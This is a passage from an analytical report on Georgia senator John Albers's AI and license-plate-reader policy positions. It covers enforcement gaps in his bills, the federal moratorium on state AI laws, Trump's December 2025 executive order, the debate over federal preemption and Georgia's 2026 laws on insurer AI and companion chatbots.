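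The ACLU's objection to the audit tool matters most for Albers, who relies heavily on audits. Flock cites the recent arrests as proof that the tool works, but nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool may be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation, which Albers's editorial does not ask for.

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, called the changes "window dressing". It wants police to get a warrant before they search the data, and it says "the police cannot police themselves". It was responding to Flock, but the criticism also applies to Albers's task force, which by his account consists of sheriffs, police chiefs and lawmakers. The study committee had included outside members with expertise in AI, whereas the task force's experts are mostly people who use the cameras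 or supervise those who do.

### Who would enforce the rules

SB 37 set no penalty for a public body that published a poor plan or none, and it did not assign anyone to check. Residents, reporters and voters would have had to notice any failures. HB 147 directed agencies to cooperate with the Georgia Technology Authority but also set no penalty. By contrast, Albers's consumer privacy bill, Senate Bill 111, which the Senate passed in March 2025, let the attorney general act against businesses that broke it.

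Misusing license plate reader data is already a crime, though Albers's proposals did not make it one. Under a law in force since 2018, anyone who knowingly obtains or uses a police agency's plate data for a purpose other than law enforcement commits a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature", according to Justia. Agencies must also have policies for the cameras. Offenders are hard to catch, because cases have mostly come to light when departments checked their own records. Silva (2026) reported in *2 metro Atlanta agencies promise new Flock rules amid misuse findings* that reviews in Gwinnett and Hall counties found more misuse in September.

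Albers writes that the law needs "teeth" and that oversight should be "routine rather than reactive". Regular audits would help, but he has not said what should happen to an agency that does not conduct them. Harold Jones II, the Senate's Democratic leader, has suggested barring agencies that illegally track people from using the cameras. Christopher Bruce of the ACLU of Georgia wants laws that make cities explain how they use the data and disclose misuse, which is close to what SB 37 would have required for AI.

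Albers also said in August that most of the complaints he receives concern privately operated cameras, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia task force examines misuse, privacy concerns involving Flock cameras* (2026). The criminal penalty protects data held by police agencies, so it does not seem to cover private owners who misuse footage from their own cameras. Albers told reporters that cameras on private property raise a different legal question from those on public property, but his editorial deals only with the police.

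## Congress, the White House and the authority of states

Albers would welcome a single national standard for AI, but he doubts that Congress will write one in time and says some matters belong to the states anyway. He expressed these views between September 2024 and June 2025, when he also opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. President Donald Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, and Albers has said little in public since then about who should make the rules.

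### A call from a congressman

Albers said in September 2024 that one standard for all 50 states would be welcome but was unlikely soon. Sightseers' Delight only paraphrases the remark, and he may not have meant a federal law. States can also reach a common standard without Congress by each passing the same model law.

At the February 2025 hearing on SB 37, committee chairman Brandon Beach passed on a request from Congressman Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, that the state leave AI to Congress. According to Beach, McCormick saw AI as a federal issue because the United States is competing with China and each state might set its own rules. Beach said the request would not decide the bill's fate, but he shared the concern about differing state rules. McCormick's office did not respond to the Georgia Recorder, so his argument is known only through Beach.

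Albers told the same outlet after the hearing that he had not heard from McCormick. He said SB 37 "has nothing to do with anything the federal government could do anyway", because it dealt only with state and local government. Josh McLaurin, a Democratic senator, agreed, saying Congress might regulate how AI operates but would never set up a body to advise Georgia's governments.

Albers added that Congress should deal with "certain aspects of AI", which he did not name, but that "their track record tells me they never will get anything done". He said federal action would be great "because there are a patchwork of different laws". People who want one national rule usually use the word "patchwork" for their main complaint. Albers accepted that complaint but denied that it applied to his bill.

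### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the US House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to.

The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) quotes the definition of the last category, which includes any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job. The provision did not include federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

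On June 3, state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. In *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie counts 260 signers: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Albers was the only senator among the six signers from Georgia. The signers warned that the moratorium could wipe out laws on consumer transparency, government purchases of technology, patient protection and artists' rights.

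Albers told Capitol Beat that federal lawmakers "have done nothing, and we must act to protect our citizens". He had very little confidence that they would tackle something as complex as AI, because "these are the same people who cannot balance a budget".

Albers's budget remark is more a jibe than an argument about AI, but he was right that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Todd Jones, the Republican who chairs the Georgia House's technology committee, objected to the moratorium's length, saying "Ten years is untenable" because AI was changing so fast. Albers didn't mention the length in his quoted comments, so they don't show whether he would accept a shorter pause.

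Other Georgia Republicans took similar positions. Governor Brian Kemp joined other Republican governors in signing a June letter (Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues, 2025) against a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress from Rome, Georgia, said she would have voted against the budget bill if she had known about the moratorium.

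On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. About 280 state lawmakers objected in another letter, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Jones signed it. Congress again declined to pass preemption.

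### The executive order

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal officials to act against state laws until one exists:

- The attorney general was to create a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
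- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that pass or enforce AI laws in conflict with the order.
- Two of the president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress to override conflicting state laws.

The advisers' bill could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on most matters concerning data centers, or on state governments' purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposed bill, though some news coverage described them as applying to the whole order. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such list, although the administration would have little to gain from suing over a law against child abuse images.

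The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order alone cannot displace state law, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized. Companies must keep obeying a state's AI law unless a court strikes it down. Even without a court ruling, the threat to funding could still deter legislators from passing a law.

Albers responded in a statement to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution for its article *Trump wants states to back down on AI laws* (2026), last updated on January 9. He said that guardrails were important as AI became a bigger part of people's lives, and that government's role was "not to slow innovation, but to help build public trust" by making sure new technology is used ethically, safely and accountably.

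Albers does not mention the order in the quoted words. A supporter of the order could agree with the first half of the sentence and an opponent with the second. In the same article, Jones attacked Washington for taking power from the states while failing to act itself. Albers had said something similar seven months earlier. The newspaper noted that the order put Republican legislators in a tricky position in an election year, and Albers was on the ballot that November, which may explain his restraint. But he had already opposed part of Trump's main budget bill, and the newspaper may not have printed his whole statement.

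### Which matters belong to the states

If Congress does act, Albers's wish for one standard would favor a federal law, at least a good one, and his doubts about Congress would no longer apply. Only his third argument, that some matters belong to the states, would still give Georgia a reason to keep its own rules.

His bills offer a way to test that claim. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, sorted state laws by whether the moratorium would have blocked them. Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the supporters of the moratorium read it more narrowly. Her reading, applied to SB 9 and SB 37, gives roughly these results:

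| Provision | Under the moratorium | Under the exemptions in Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 9 as filed: crime of distributing AI-made abuse images | Enforceable | Exempt as child safety |
| SB 9 as filed: longer sentences for crimes committed with AI | Probably enforceable | Mostly not exempt |
| SB 9, House text: crime of election interference | Enforceable | Not exempt |
| SB 9, House text: AI notices in campaign advertisements | Probably blocked | Not exempt |
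| SB 37: public AI usage plans | Probably blocked for commercial AI | Exempt for state agencies, unclear for local governments |
| SB 37: advisory board | Probably unaffected | Exempt |

The provision is not exempt, but the advisers could propose that Congress override it only if it conflicted with the order's policy of light regulation.

Most of SB 9 could have survived the moratorium because it is mostly criminal law, and Cantwell concluded that states could have kept criminal penalties for spreading deepfakes. The moratorium would have blocked civil rules on AI in political advertising, including the labels that Albers later defended, while leaving in place the part of the House text that free-speech groups liked least.

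In February 2025, Albers said that SB 37 had nothing to do with anything the federal government could do. But three months later the House passed a provision that, by Cantwell's reading, would have stopped states from enforcing rules on how their own agencies buy and use commercial AI. On that reading, the ban would have covered SB 37's usage plans, because most cities and school systems buy their AI rather than build it. It would have changed little in practice, because SB 37 had no penalties to enforce.

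Albers may have been right about what Congress could lawfully do, as opposed to what it might try. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, note that under Supreme Court precedent Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private companies or people in that field. Hung argues that the moratorium was also in tension with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. A federal ban on Georgia's instructions to its own counties would have been especially vulnerable to such a challenge. Albers has not made this constitutional argument in his reported comments.

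Trump's order comes closer to Albers's view, since it leaves state governments' use of AI to the states. But the exemption refers to "State government", while SB 37 also covered every county, city and school system. Georgia could argue that these bodies are part of state government because the state charters them, as Albers told WUGA in 2024.

The moratorium was more likely to block the study committee's recommendations for companies than to block either bill. It would probably have blocked a duty to disclose the use of AI, because that duty applies only to AI. The costlier recommendation, to treat AI like physical products in liability law, had a better chance of surviving because the moratorium exempted rules that treated AI like comparable technology.

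### The case for preemption

The case for preemption is strongest for companies that develop large AI models. They sell much the same product in every state and cannot easily build a separate version for each one. A strict law in one large state can therefore change what people in Georgia can buy, although Georgians had no vote on it. Complying with several sets of rules also costs a startup proportionately more than it costs a large company.

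Frazier and Thierer made this case in June 2025, using two bills then pending in New York and Illinois as their example. Together, the bills would have required developers to follow separate reporting rules and undergo regular outside audits. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, which had praised Albers's study committee a year earlier. The example is less hypothetical now that both states have passed laws on the largest developers, effective at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

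Supporters of preemption also cite national security. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a group of advocacy organizations, calls differing state rules a threat to it. The signers asked only for a temporary override of state rules while Congress develops a lasting national framework, which is easier to defend than a ten-year ban with nothing to follow it.

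Albers's main answer is that Congress will not act in time. This is a good reply to people who want states to wait for federal rules, but a poor one to people who think AI needs few new rules of any kind. Frazier and Thierer point out that in the 1990s Congress restricted state regulation of telecommunications and taxes on internet access without creating a new regime to replace them, and they credit this restraint with helping the internet grow. They add that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI. On this view, Congress's inaction is a sensible policy, and Albers has not explained why that view is wrong.

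The history of federal preemption gives him some support. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has usually put a federal rule in their place, and that it has rarely taken over a whole policy area. In September 2025, they thought the feared conflict among state laws had not arrived. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-made sexual images, 17 acted against deceptive AI in political advertising, and 16 set up bodies to study AI in government or society. SB 9 and SB 37 dealt with these subjects, where the case for national uniformity is weakest.

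So Albers can defend his own bills without answering the best argument against state regulation. He has not said whether states should regulate the companies that develop AI models, which "aspects" he would leave to Congress, or how he would respond to McCormick's point about China. A federal law limited to model developers might suit him, but it could also rule out some of his study committee's recommendations.

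### Georgia and Congress in 2026

Georgia Republicans passed two AI laws in 2026 and tried not to provoke the White House. Kay Kirkpatrick's SB 444 requires a human to take part when a health insurer denies treatment. Kirkpatrick contacted the Trump administration to check that it had no objection, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House*. The bill became law on May 5, according to BillTrack50's *Private Review Agents* (2026).

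SB 540, by Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte, covers chatbots that act as companions. It requires them to remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, or every hour if the user is a child. Companies must have a plan for users in crisis and keep the chatbots from simulating romance with children. The attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Online Internet Safety; certain disclosures related to conversational AI services; require*. Kemp signed the bill on May 11.

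The sponsors fitted SB 540 to Trump's order through both its subject and its timing. Anavitarte's announcement, the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026), presents child safety as a field in which the president accepts a role for states. The law does not take effect until July 1, 2027, and Jones said the delay gave Washington "about a year and three months to get it right". Georgia wrote its own rule and left Congress time to replace it, a practical answer to the problem Albers had described in 2024 and 2025.

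Albers sponsored neither bill. FastDemocracy's *Private Review Agents* (2026) lists the 49 senators who voted for SB 444 on February 11, and he does not seem to be among them. He may have been absent, been excused or voted no. The Senate first passed SB 540 on March 6, 54–0, so he did not oppose it then, but the published totals don't show whether he voted. One senator voted against the final version on March 27. Albers has made no reported comment on either law.

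The push for federal preemption resumed in March. On March 18, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill for a single set of national AI rules, and the White House published its own legislative framework two days later. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* describes overriding state law as a clear priority of both, though their approaches differed.

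In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called this "an incredibly broad preemption regime" in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the draft. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that it would freeze state protections without creating a federal framework to replace them, and that technology companies would use it in court to challenge laws it was never meant to cover.

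Three Georgia representatives, Lee Hawkins, Don Parsons and Jones, signed, but Albers did not. That is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he may not have seen the letter. The draft would also have threatened his own work less than the moratorium did, because SB 9 and SB 37 dealt with the use of AI, not the development of models.

Congress has so far met his low expectations. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

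Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major new bills to regulate the most advanced AI, including one by Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws. The bills would give Albers national rules and let Georgia go further, but companies would still face differing state laws. None had passed by December 4, 2026, and Albers does not appear to have commented on them or on the June draft.
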